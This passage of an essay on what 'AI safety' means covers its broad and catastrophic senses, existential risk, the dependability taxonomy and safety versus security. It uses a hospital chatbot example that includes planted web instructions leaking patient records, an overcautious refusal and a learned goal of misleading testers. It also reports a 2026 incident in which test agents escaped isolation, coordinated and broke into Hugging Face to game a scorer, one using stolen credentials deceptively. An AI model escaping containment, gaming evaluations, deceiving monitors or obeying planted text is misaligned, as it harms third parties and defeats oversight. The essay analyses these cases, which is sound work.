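| A driverless car misreads stop signs and crashes | Physical or psychological harm to people, and physical damage to property or the environment |
| A health screening tool is as good as existing services overall but works less well on dark skin | Wider harms, such as unfairness, whose final result is one of those core harms |
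| A tool for doctors weakens trust in human clinical judgement | Wider harms that directly cause a core harm |
| A model spreads fake news that erodes confidence in regulators | Wider harms that contribute indirectly to a core harm |
| A sentencing tool makes racially biased recommendations | All ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms |
| AI-generated posts undermine confidence in an election result | All ethical, legal, social, political and economic harms |

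They think the widest scope might overwhelm current safety methods, and they favour the next one down, which includes indirect contributions to a core harm. Under that scope, fake news about a medicines regulator would matter to a safety engineer because it might lead people to stop taking a medicine that works.

This compromise is workable, but it doesn't fit the sentencing tool well. Habli and McDermid say that biased sentencing might be relevant, although its direct impact is harder to establish. Yet an extra year in prison seems at least as direct a harm as a loss of trust in doctors. Habli and McDermid leave open whether safety engineering will expand to cover the wider harms or a new profession called "AI safety" will take them on.

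### The sociotechnical case

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in the journal Science a few months before the Bletchley summit, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that the mainly technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a wider, "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that such an approach considers the risks of AI as part of the larger social systems to which AI belongs.

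Lazar and Nelson also complained that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. In their view, companies and governments had used earlier digital technologies to pursue profit and power at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, so making AI safe meant protecting those values too.

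A group at Google DeepMind turned the sociotechnical idea into a plan for testing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed evaluating a system at three levels, which they illustrate with misinformation:

- **Capability:** how often does the system produce false statements?
- **Human interaction:** do people believe them, given who is using the system and whether it labels its output clearly?
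- **Systemic impact:** do the false statements damage public knowledge or trust in the media, and are there institutions that can correct them?

A high accuracy score is evidence only about capability, a point Weidinger and colleagues take from system safety. Researchers can work on all the levels at once, and the levels can affect one another. For example, the views of the people who label training data can influence the next version of a model.

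Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the engineering view and cite Weidinger and colleagues as an example of it. This seems unfair, because Weidinger and colleagues borrow a principle from system safety but also call for studies of society as a whole, which need social scientists as much as engineers. They also hoped their approach would bring the ethics and safety communities together, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini want too.

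### Whether the word now covers too much

After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said that the countries' joint declaration had stretched safety to include human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, "pretty much all values under the sun." Fearnley and Habli treat his remark and a comparison by the journalist Reed Albergotti as an objection to widening the term. They think the objection reflects worries that AI safety will be expected to do too much and that nobody will know what the term means.

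Tasioulas was less hostile than this suggests. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), he also hoped that governments had recognised that a focus on existential risk was too restrictive, and suggested that "safety" might have been a neutral enough word for rival factions to agree on. On the same page, his colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. Tasioulas was describing the declaration and Mittelstadt the summit's focus, so stating broad values evidently didn't guarantee that the programme of work would cover them.

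His remark also doesn't quite apply to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, because they leave out work that isn't about harm. The Sustainable Development Goals include good education and economic growth, so a project to build a better AI tutor would serve them without being about harm.

Vagueness is a more serious problem. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* points out that the document listed privacy alongside human rights, and fairness alongside ethics, as if they were separate values. It also raises a concern from before the declaration that calling everything "safety" would make regulation look like a technical problem for experts, when it needs wide public debate. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) notes that when Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", her speech still tied policy to the goal of "safe AI". Some doubts about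 the word "safety" therefore come from people who share the wider concerns.

Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, make sure products were safe and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no single agency or profession could deal with every effect of AI, so people shouldn't use one term for all of them.

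The comparison is good evidence against having a single agency, but it doesn't show that a single term would be a mistake. American workers can take a discrimination complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and the phrase "workers' rights" covers the work of both agencies. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't rely entirely on this reply, because they want organisations to merge their ethics and safety teams as well as use one name for both. The merged teams would still need specialists, and a company would have to decide which of them had the final say.

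Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to lend fairly are different problems that need different names. Nelson replied that the meaning of safety had always been broad, and that Britain was the one trying to narrow it. The meaning may always have been broad for the trust and safety teams she mentioned, but it wasn't in *Concrete Problems*.

Albergotti also predicted that a wider meaning would expose work on catastrophic risks to political attack. Events in 2025 partly confirmed this. Krueger, in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, complains that the Trump administration and technology companies used the association of AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment and human extinction. But the American and British governments both kept testing models for dangerous abilities, while Britain's institute gave up work on bias.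 Bias research therefore seems to have lost more than research on catastrophic risks did, at least in government.

### One concept, separate measures

A broad concept of safety doesn't require a single measure for every harm. Weidinger and colleagues would use different methods at each of their three levels, and Silva and Oduro found a company whose procedures separate different kinds of harm. NVIDIA's framework for managing risks from advanced models includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which the company refers to an independent AI ethics committee. Most such frameworks have no threshold for discrimination.

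Fearnley and Habli think a wider meaning could even make safety cases clearer. If "safe" could mean safe from physical injury, anxiety or misinformation, developers have to say which they mean, how they have reduced the risk, and for whom. This would work only if somebody, such as a regulator, insisted on the details. Otherwise a company could test for one harm and let the public assume it had tested for the rest.

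Keeping the measures separate also helps because reducing one harm can increase another. Weidinger and colleagues mention filters for toxic language that remove too much material from some social groups. A single safety score that combined the two effects might improve while those groups became less visible. With separate scores, evaluators can see the conflict, but they still have to decide how much of one harm to accept to prevent the other, and a definition of safety that includes both does not help them decide.

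Fearnley and colleagues would use two terms to separate the harms. "Safe AI" would limit physical and psychological harm, while "ethical AI" would include those aims and also address social, political and economic harm. The disadvantage, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about, is that a government convening experts on safe AI might leave out everybody who studies discrimination.

### Work on harm that the definition leaves out

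Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition excludes some research closely related to harm. If a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, an explanation may help her challenge the decision without improving the next one. Research on such explanations doesn't necessarily aim to prevent harm, so it may fall outside AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also class accountability mainly as a matter of justice for people whom AI has already harmed, though research on it counts as safety research when it aims to prevent more harm.

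Research on whether something is harmful also often falls outside this definition of safety. Under this definition, safety researchers assume that an outcome is bad and measurable, then study how to prevent it. But people disagree about whether a statistical measure can capture fairness, and until that is settled, a safety researcher can't know whether a new hiring model is an improvement. Because the definition doesn't specify what counts as harm, the field would depend on work that it doesn't include.

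The boundary of AI safety is hardest to draw for questions about power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the concentration of power in private hands clearly belongs to AI safety, but that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. So a study of how to stop an AI company from gaining control over public debate would be safety research, but a study of whether any company could have a right to that control might not be.

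## The view that safety should mean preventing catastrophe

Some people who work on extinction risk don't want one word to cover both unfair loans and human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this view the "Catastrophic Conception" and say it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Some supporters reserve the word "safety" for very large harms. The European Network for AI Safety, which Fearnley and Habli quote, describes AI safety as safeguarding humanity "from uncontrollable AI scenarios". Others prefer a more specific term. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti in 2024 that people should "just be more precise" about what worries them. He guessed that "safety" already covered about as much as it could before people started adding other adjectives.

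### Sharper names

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) used the term "existential safety" to mean humanity's survival. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at Berkeley, explained the choice in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said that from about 2015, researchers who cared about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it, at a time when computer scientists rarely discussed bad outcomes of any kind. By 2020 he had often heard people say that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", which he thought was confusing. He wanted "AI safety" to cover both cars and superintelligence, with a separate name for the extreme case.

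Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses the same definition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) similarly covers any catastrophe that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, even if some people survive.

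Other researchers switched to "alignment". Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, says people invented the term for the hard technical problem of building a system whose goals are close enough to yours that you can safely hand things over to it. Then OpenAI built GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It would translate "apple" into French if a user first listed other fruits with their translations, but it didn't follow plain instructions. Companies used alignment techniques to turn such models into products, and many researchers came to use "alignment" for getting a language model to do what people want. One of them told Krueger that he worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff".

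Krueger objects that the everyday use of "alignment" hides two problems. A model may seem aligned when nobody can tell whether it is, and an AI that faithfully serves a company may still harm people if the company cares only about profit. The 2022 post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* preferred "alignment" to "safety", partly because people thought a harmless but useless machine would count as a success for "safety". But the post already described "alignment" as sliding backwards "on the semantic treadmill". Yudkowsky later promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", a term whose meaning would be hard to dilute, but it never caught on widely.

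A new name therefore seems to stay precise for a few years at most. "AI existential safety" may stay precise longer than "alignment" because the harm is in the name, so applying it to rude chatbots would be an obvious misuse.

### The size of the harm

The simplest reason for focusing on catastrophe is its scale. Critch and Krueger point out that extinction would also end every benefit people hope to get from AI. They focus on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

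*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) reports a popular argument that AI safety should deal only with existential risks because they have the highest stakes. It replies that smaller harms can also build up to such a catastrophe. Following Kasirzadeh (2025), it calls these risks "accumulative", as distinct from "decisive" risks such as a sudden takeover. For example, if AI makes prosperity less widely shared, the resulting polarisation could destabilise a society over many years.

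If that is right, restricting safety to the largest harms doesn't restrict it to a few subjects. Critch came to a similar conclusion while trying to prevent extinction. In 2020 he scored ten research areas, and these are five of them:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
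| Learning people's preferences | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", and they are not evidence that fairness research reduces the risk of extinction. But they show that a person can hold the catastrophic view and still rate fairness well above robustness. Part of his reasoning was that companies will pay for robustness anyway, because they can't sell products that break in unfamiliar conditions. They have no similar commercial reason to pay for work on problems that involve many people and many AI systems at once. He also told colleagues not to get angry with people who study unfair loans, since both groups were trying to get computer scientists to talk about harm.

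### Only one chance

Engineers have made many technologies safer by studying accidents. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that they won't be able to do this with artificial superintelligence (ASI). He compares it with space probes, including the Mars Observer, which launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million and went silent 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could investigate the loss and build other probes, but nobody would be left to investigate if a superintelligence killed everyone.

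According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares believe people could solve alignment by trial and error, as they did with flight, if they could try again after fatal mistakes.

In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, readers quoted critics of Yudkowsky's earlier writing who say there will be plenty of trial and error first. Paul Christiano expects researchers to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments". Joe Carlsmith adds that they might catch weaker systems trying to take over. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this. They say the question is whether researchers will learn *enough*, because a system that could kill everyone may behave differently from one that couldn't. In 2020, Critch and Krueger similarly worried that techniques that work on present systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense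 of security.

The two sides mostly disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle this. Another pointed out that a country may also get only one chance to win a war, yet countries do win wars. Having a single chance makes failure worse, but it makes failure more likely only because there are no earlier failures to learn from.

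Irreversibility is a better reason than scale for having a separate term for preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the same techniques often help with small and large harms, which is true of techniques for training and testing a model. But a company that finds bias in a hiring tool can correct the tool before it assesses the next applicants, which protects them even though it doesn't undo the harm to the people already rejected. Developers can't rely on corrections after release if the first serious failure may leave no chance to make them.

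### Few people working on it

*Loss of control*, by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that too few people work on the problem. The organisation had estimated that in 2022 about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100, but thinks there are probably a few thousand, not all of whom work on power-seeking AI. By comparison, one environmental charity, The Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

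Critch and Krueger quote an explanation from Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) of why extinction risk is neglected. Someone who pays to reduce the risk gets no noticeable benefit, so markets provide too little protection. Politicians may not plan far beyond their time in office, and people are bad at estimating the probability of rare or unprecedented events. Burnham's campaign for an international agreement shows that at least some politicians now take the risk seriously, but markets still provide too little protection.

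The headcount depends on what people call "safety". The figure of 1,100 covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, which is why 80,000 Hours considers it too low. Adding everyone who works on fairness, privacy and content moderation would make the field look much larger without adding anyone who works on loss of control. A minister who asked how many people worked on AI safety could then get a reassuring but misleading answer. This is a good reason to count work on loss of control separately, but a funder could do that whatever the work is called. Critics also say the focus on extinction already draws attention away from other harms.

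### What "catastrophic" meant to engineers

Existential risk seems to fall within the 2004 taxonomy's definition of safety, although Fearnley and Habli describe it as a "speculative" concern outside safety's engineering roots. Avižienis and colleagues set no upper limit on the "catastrophic consequences" in that definition, and human extinction meets their test for a catastrophic failure because the harm would vastly exceed the benefit of any service.

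They also predicted that some challenges would arise unexpectedly, as systems became too complex for people to understand. Their example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. They mentioned the danger only briefly and did not analyse it, but these leading dependability engineers evidently thought it was relevant to their subject.

The two ideas of catastrophe still differ in how harm is measured. In the taxonomy, the severity of a failure is relative to the benefit of the service. If a medical system saves 1,000 lives when it works and a failure kills 1,000 people, that failure would be minor on a literal reading, because the harm only equals the benefit. A failure that killed as many people would be catastrophic in a system that recommends films. People who worry about existential risk use an absolute threshold, so the end of humanity counts as a catastrophe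 whatever the system's benefits.

The two views also differ over recovery. In the dependability taxonomy, a service failure begins an outage that lasts until somebody restores the service. A plane crash is permanent for its victims, but the airline keeps flying and engineers can fix the fault in other aircraft. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to restore the service or fix the fault.

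The largest difference is in how engineers decide whether a danger is acceptable. They rank failures by severity and generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. A specification states how frequent and severe failures may be, for particular classes of faults and a particular environment. For example, Avižienis and colleagues report that the original availability requirements for a new American air traffic control system allowed a complete outage of 3 seconds a year, and that a new contract in 1994 relaxed this to 5 minutes. Engineers could argue about whether either figure was achievable because they knew what the system was supposed to do and where it would operate.

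For loss of control over future AI, nobody has an agreed specification or an accepted maximum probability. Critch offers something close to a target by imagining that people carry out a risky AI operation a million times. If $q$ is the chance that one operation causes a catastrophe, and the operations are independent, then being 55% sure of avoiding catastrophe altogether requires

$$(1-q)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.55, \qquad q \approx 0.0000006.$$

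Each operation would have to be about 99.99994% safe, which resembles the demands that engineers place on critical equipment. But an engineer can test a brake thousands of times and count the failures. Nobody should run a test that could end in extinction, and it is again unclear how well results from weaker systems would apply to stronger ones. Even a 55% chance of avoiding extinction is a very low standard.

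### Risks without a precedent

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) says the book's main claim is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

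The lack of a precedent is a weaker objection. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that people couldn't be having the conversation if extinction had already happened. Engineers also plan for accidents that have never occurred. Leveson and Harvey reasoned backwards from the possible loss of a spacecraft to find a sequence of events that could have destroyed it. A commenter in the discussion of *Irretrievability* says that before the Chernobyl disaster, at least two people had independently worked out how that type of reactor could explode in the conditions in which it later did. The commenter adds that a technical fix seemed too expensive, so the manuals told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control system didn't display the value they needed to watch.

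This reply justifies treating loss of control as a hazard, since hazard analysis needs only a plausible path to harm, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The people who foresaw the reactor explosion had a particular design to study and well-tested physics to apply, and nobody has either for a superintelligence.

Past experience can't supply the missing number. To estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes, Critch and Krueger use Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for predicting an event from its record. If something has happened $k$ times in $n$ periods, the estimated chance that it will happen in the next one is

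$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

If an event has occurred in $k$ of $n$ past periods, the rule of succession estimates its chance of occurring in the next period as $(k+1)/(n+2)$. Humanity has survived the past 100 centuries, so the estimated chance of extinction in the next century is 1/102, or about 1%, which is treated as an upper limit. Superintelligence has no past periods to count, so $k$ and $n$ are both zero and the formula gives 1/2, which is only its built-in assumption.

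Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on argument and judgement. 80,000 Hours notes that even Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two prominent sceptics, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. It adds that if a plane had a 1% chance of crashing, its passengers would want people working on it. The comparison is persuasive, but a plane's risk is per flight, and 80,000 Hours gives no period for the 1%. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, a 1% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths. Starr's proposed limit for nuclear power, one death a year for every 10,000 people, would allow 800,000 a year worldwide. A 1% risk spread over a century would just meet that limit, but the same risk over the next ten years would be ten times the limit.

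## Whether reliability, security, fairness and safety can be kept apart in learned systems

Even people who define AI safety broadly have to decide which failures it includes. Suppose a hospital offers patients and staff a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and can read web pages. Six things go wrong with it, and an engineer tries to classify them using the 2004 taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues.

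The taxonomy sorts faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault arises during development or use, whether it comes from inside or outside the system, and whether somebody introduced it with a malicious objective. Each viewpoint has two options, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and Avižienis and colleagues identified 31 of them as likely. The engineer's results might look like this:

| Event | Fault | Failure | Attribute lost |
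|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for a patient with a rare kidney disorder | Too few similar cases in training | Wrong content, with no warning | Reliability; also safety if the patient is badly hurt |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make the chatbot send out a patient's records | The planted text, and the model's readiness to follow it | Unauthorised disclosure | Confidentiality, and therefore security |
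| Worse answers for speakers of a dialect | Too little of the dialect in training | Wrong content for some users | Reliability for those users; none for the inequality itself |
| Refusal to tell a nurse how much of a drug is dangerous | An overcautious filter | No useful answer | Availability |
| The same information given to a poisoner | None, or a gap in the specification | None, or an answer the developers didn't want to give | Safety, possibly without any failure |
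| Keeping patients worried so that they come back | Training that rewarded return visits | Misleading service, visible only over many conversations | Reliability; also safety if the harm is severe |

### Doses, planted instructions and refusals

The wrong dose fits the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues well. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so an investigator can identify the shortage of similar cases as the fault without finding a faulty number inside the model. If the developers didn't know about the shortage, the fault was a mistake. If they knew and released the chatbot anyway to save money, it was deliberate but nonmalicious. Either way, the wrong dose is a reliability failure, and it is also a safety failure if it seriously harms the patient. The taxonomy also distinguishes failures that a system signals from those it doesn't. A chatbot that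 detected its own uncertainty and sent the patient to a pharmacist would still have failed to give a dose, but with much less danger to the patient.

The planted instructions involve two faults. The text on the web page is an external, malicious fault, and it does damage only because the chatbot has a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets an external one harm the system. Avižienis and colleagues compare this with radiation disrupting an unshielded computer. The comparison also fits the chatbot, but its vulnerability is harder to fix than missing shielding because the chatbot is meant to follow instructions written in ordinary language. If the hidden text had changed a dose instead of extracting records, the same two faults could have killed somebody, which would have been a safety failure with a security cause.

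Refusing the nurse resembles what the taxonomy calls a false alarm, in which a mechanism for detecting failures reports one that hasn't happened. The refusal reduces availability for the nurse, and it may also harm the patient if she was checking a dose the patient had already taken.

### Unequal answers

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure *inconsistent* when different users perceive the incorrect service differently, and some may even perceive correct service. For example, a faulty clock might report noon to one computer and one o'clock to another. This is dangerous because the computers need the same time and may act on different ones. In the dialect case, some users also get good service while others get bad service, but patients ask different questions and do not need matching answers. The problem is that one group of patients gets worse help.

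Suppose the chatbot is right 98% of the time for most users and 90% of the time for speakers of the dialect, who make up 5% of users. Its overall reliability is

$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 90\% = 97.6\%.$$

A hospital that required 97% accuracy overall would accept the chatbot, even though dialect speakers get wrong answers five times as often as other users. The developers could remove this inequality by lowering accuracy for the other users to 90%, the same as for dialect speakers. The chatbot would then be less reliable but, at least by this measure, fairer, so fairness can't simply be a kind of reliability.

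The taxonomy's limits on how often a system may fail can still help. The hospital could require 97% for every group of users, much as Koopman and Widen would limit the risk to pedestrians separately from the total risk. That would make part of fairness a reliability requirement. Somebody still has to choose the groups, and the five attributes don't help with that choice.

### Help for a poisoner

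Suppose the chatbot does answer the question about a dangerous amount. A nurse and a poisoner type the same words and get the same accurate answer. The taxonomy defines an error as part of a system's state, and the chatbot's state is the same in both conversations, so either both contain an error or neither does. If both do, the chatbot failed when it gave the nurse accurate information that she needed. If neither does, the poisoner received correct service and no failure occurred, even if the poisoner uses the answer to kill someone.

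An engineer could reasonably say that the chatbot fails when it helps a poisoner, because a failure is a departure from what people intend the system to do, and the hospital never intended that. But then the chatbot's correctness depends on a fact about the user that it can't observe. The engineer could widen the system to include the hospital's login, which could check who is a nurse, and the fault would then be a missing access control. This wouldn't work for a chatbot open to the public, and it wouldn't stop a nurse who is a poisoner.

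The category of malicious faults doesn't cover someone who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning. Avižienis and colleagues list three goals behind such faults: to disrupt or halt service, to access confidential information, or to modify the system improperly. The poisoner has none of these goals and needs the chatbot to work properly. *Concrete Problems* also kept abuse separate from security in 2016.

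In the dependability taxonomy, faults can cause errors, which can cause failures with catastrophic consequences. Misuse can lead to such consequences without any fault, error or failure. Leveson's approach handles misuse better because an analyst can start from the harm, such as a poisoning, and look for ways to prevent it, whether or not any component has failed.

Refusing the nurse and helping the poisoner are also two possible results of one decision. Let $p$ be the chance that a person asking the question means harm, $H$ the expected harm from answering such a person, and $C$ the cost of refusing somebody with a good reason to ask. Refusing everyone does less harm overall when

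$$pH > (1-p)C.$$

If 1 in 100,000 people who ask is a poisoner, and helping a poisoner is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a nurse, the chatbot should answer, but it should refuse if helping a poisoner is a million times as bad. Either policy will sometimes have a bad result, and the developers will have chosen the policy knowing this. The nearest category in the taxonomy is a deliberate, nonmalicious fault. Such faults usually come from trade-offs, and people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong.

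### A goal nobody intended

In the last case, the developers trained the chatbot partly on whether patients came back, and it learned to keep them slightly worried about their health. It can do this without giving any false answers. The fault is in the training objective, and the failure is that the chatbot's behavior departs from what the hospital wanted. So far, this is a fairly ordinary accident in Amodei and colleagues' sense of the word.

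The fault becomes harder to classify if the chatbot also works against attempts to correct it, for instance by answering more calmly whenever it detects a test. In the taxonomy, an *intruder* is something that tries to exceed its authority and alter a service. Avižienis and colleagues say intruders may be "humans and other systems", and their examples include malicious software. But they judge whether a fault is malicious by the objective of the developers or of the people who interact with the system. A virus is malicious because a person meant it to do harm. Nobody meant the chatbot to mislead its testers, so the fault is nonmalicious, even though the hospital now needs the kind of defences it would use against an intruder.

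Their prediction of surprises like HAL doesn't resolve this, because they separately predicted new forms of malice, which they attributed to "the dark side of human nature". A machine with harmful goals of its own would fit both predictions.

### Sorting by intent

The 2025 paper *AI Safety vs. AI Security* limits safety to unintended harm and defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. It explains the difference with a message $m$ that Alice sends to Bob. Alice attaches a checksum, $S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$, a short number calculated from the message, so that Bob can detect accidental damage in transit. Bob receives $m'$, calculates $\mathrm{CRC}(m')$ and compares it with $S$. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ.

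The best argument for sorting failures by intent is that a defence that works well against accidents may be worthless against an attacker. If Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, he can detect errors caused by noise, because noise doesn't adapt to the checksum. But Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, can change the message and attach a matching checksum. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, which nobody can calculate for a message $m$ without the secret key $k$.

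The authentication code would also catch accidental damage, but it takes more work because Alice and Bob have to share a key and keep it secret.

For the chatbot, the intent test classifies the planted instructions as a security problem and the wrong dose, the dialect, the refusal and the unintended goal as safety problems. So the test doesn't separate fairness or reliability from safety, and it wasn't designed to. The paper treats bias as a safety flaw and gives the example of a medical system that is secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased.

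The paper's summary for chatbots covers misuse under both safety, which includes avoiding "inherently harmful instructions", and security, which includes preventing the intentional production of disinformation or malicious code. If a would-be poisoner tricks the chatbot's filter into letting a request through, that is a security problem because it attacks the chatbot's operations, but a poisoner who simply asks for instructions hasn't attacked the chatbot. The user intends the harm and the developers don't, and the paper's two definitions don't specify whose intention counts.

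### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

Some safety engineers had already argued against treating safety and security separately. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) wrote that critical infrastructure could no longer rely on isolation from the outside world, because it used commodity hardware and standard networks, and its supposed "air gap" was often a myth. Bloomfield later wrote with Rushby about building safe systems around untrusted AI.

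Their example is a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The hazards stay the same when an attacker is present, but the engineers have to reconsider how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident. Several claims in the case then need more support:

- The pump the hospital receives is equivalent to the one assessors examined. Somebody may have tampered with it on the way.
- The pump will remain safe in future. Attackers and their tools will improve during its lifetime, as well as parts wearing out.
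- The evidence is sound. A testing tool might deliberately leave out a problem it had found.

Taken literally, the slogan would mean that no system is safe, because none is completely secure. NPSA's *Security-informed safety*, guidance from Britain's protective security authority, repeats the slogan but takes it to mean that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. Bloomfield and colleagues also keep the distinction, dividing a claim that a system is safe and secure into issues of safety only, security only, and both. For the chatbot, an embarrassing leak that hurts nobody physically would be a security issue only, the wrong dose would be a safety issue only, and a dose changed by planted text would be both.

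They also give a rough test, in which safety means protecting the environment from the system and security means protecting the system from the environment. By this test the poisoner is a safety problem, because the chatbot's answer harms somebody outside it, and nobody has to decide whose intention matters. The planted instructions are both a security and a safety problem, because the web page manipulates the chatbot and the chatbot then harms a patient.

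Safety and security have been slow to combine in practice. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), guidance from the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, says in its abstract that there was still little advice on how to structure a joint argument. The security researcher Ross Anderson offers one reason in his lecture slides, *Safety and Security*. He notes that the two communities follow similar processes but use different terms. Safety engineers go from hazard analysis to a safety case, and security engineers go from a threat model to a security policy. He adds that people's appetite for risk changes when there is an adversary.

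### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested these distinctions. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers, could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies to public products, to find out the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

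Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The attackers mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had the expected answers but assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have raised their scores.

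Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had called in forensic specialists and told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the event as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

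The Hugging Face incident was an attack to Hugging Face but an accident to OpenAI, whose *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI's first public statement (2026) appeared under the heading "Security" but ended with a quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, about how to solve "AI safety".

Hugging Face had a problem like the nurse's when its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", so the staff switched to an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers. The safeguards, which AI companies had adopted for safety, had made it harder for a victim to restore its security.

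### An attack without an attacker

The 2004 taxonomy explains Hugging Face's side of the event quite well. The company's software had vulnerabilities, an external fault exploited them, and the company lost confidentiality and integrity. But the taxonomy classes every intrusion attempt as malicious and defines malice by a human objective, and no human had such an objective in this case.

Several nonmalicious faults were on OpenAI's side. The test included broken tasks, and the agents shared software that had weaknesses. OpenAI had also decided not to run its usual monitoring on these tests, which looks like a deliberate fault that people recognised only afterwards. OpenAI's investigation found that agents in one earlier training run had increasingly probed their surroundings in ways they weren't supposed to, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. This explanation depends on OpenAI's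 own analysis, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose.

It is less clear whether the agents themselves were malicious. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the group. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description, which the investigators call "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive". Other agents refused to take part, and one of them wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

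The agents therefore attacked on purpose, but they seem to have harmed Hugging Face only as a means of passing a test. Classifying the event by intent gives no clear answer, because the result depends on whose intentions count. If only human intentions count, the event was a safety failure, and Hugging Face was wrong to think of it as an attack. If the agents' intentions count, it was a security failure, and many of the dangers from misaligned objectives that *AI Safety vs. AI Security* puts under safety would be security failures too.

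Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) offers a third way to sort such cases. It defines security failures by their effect, which is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

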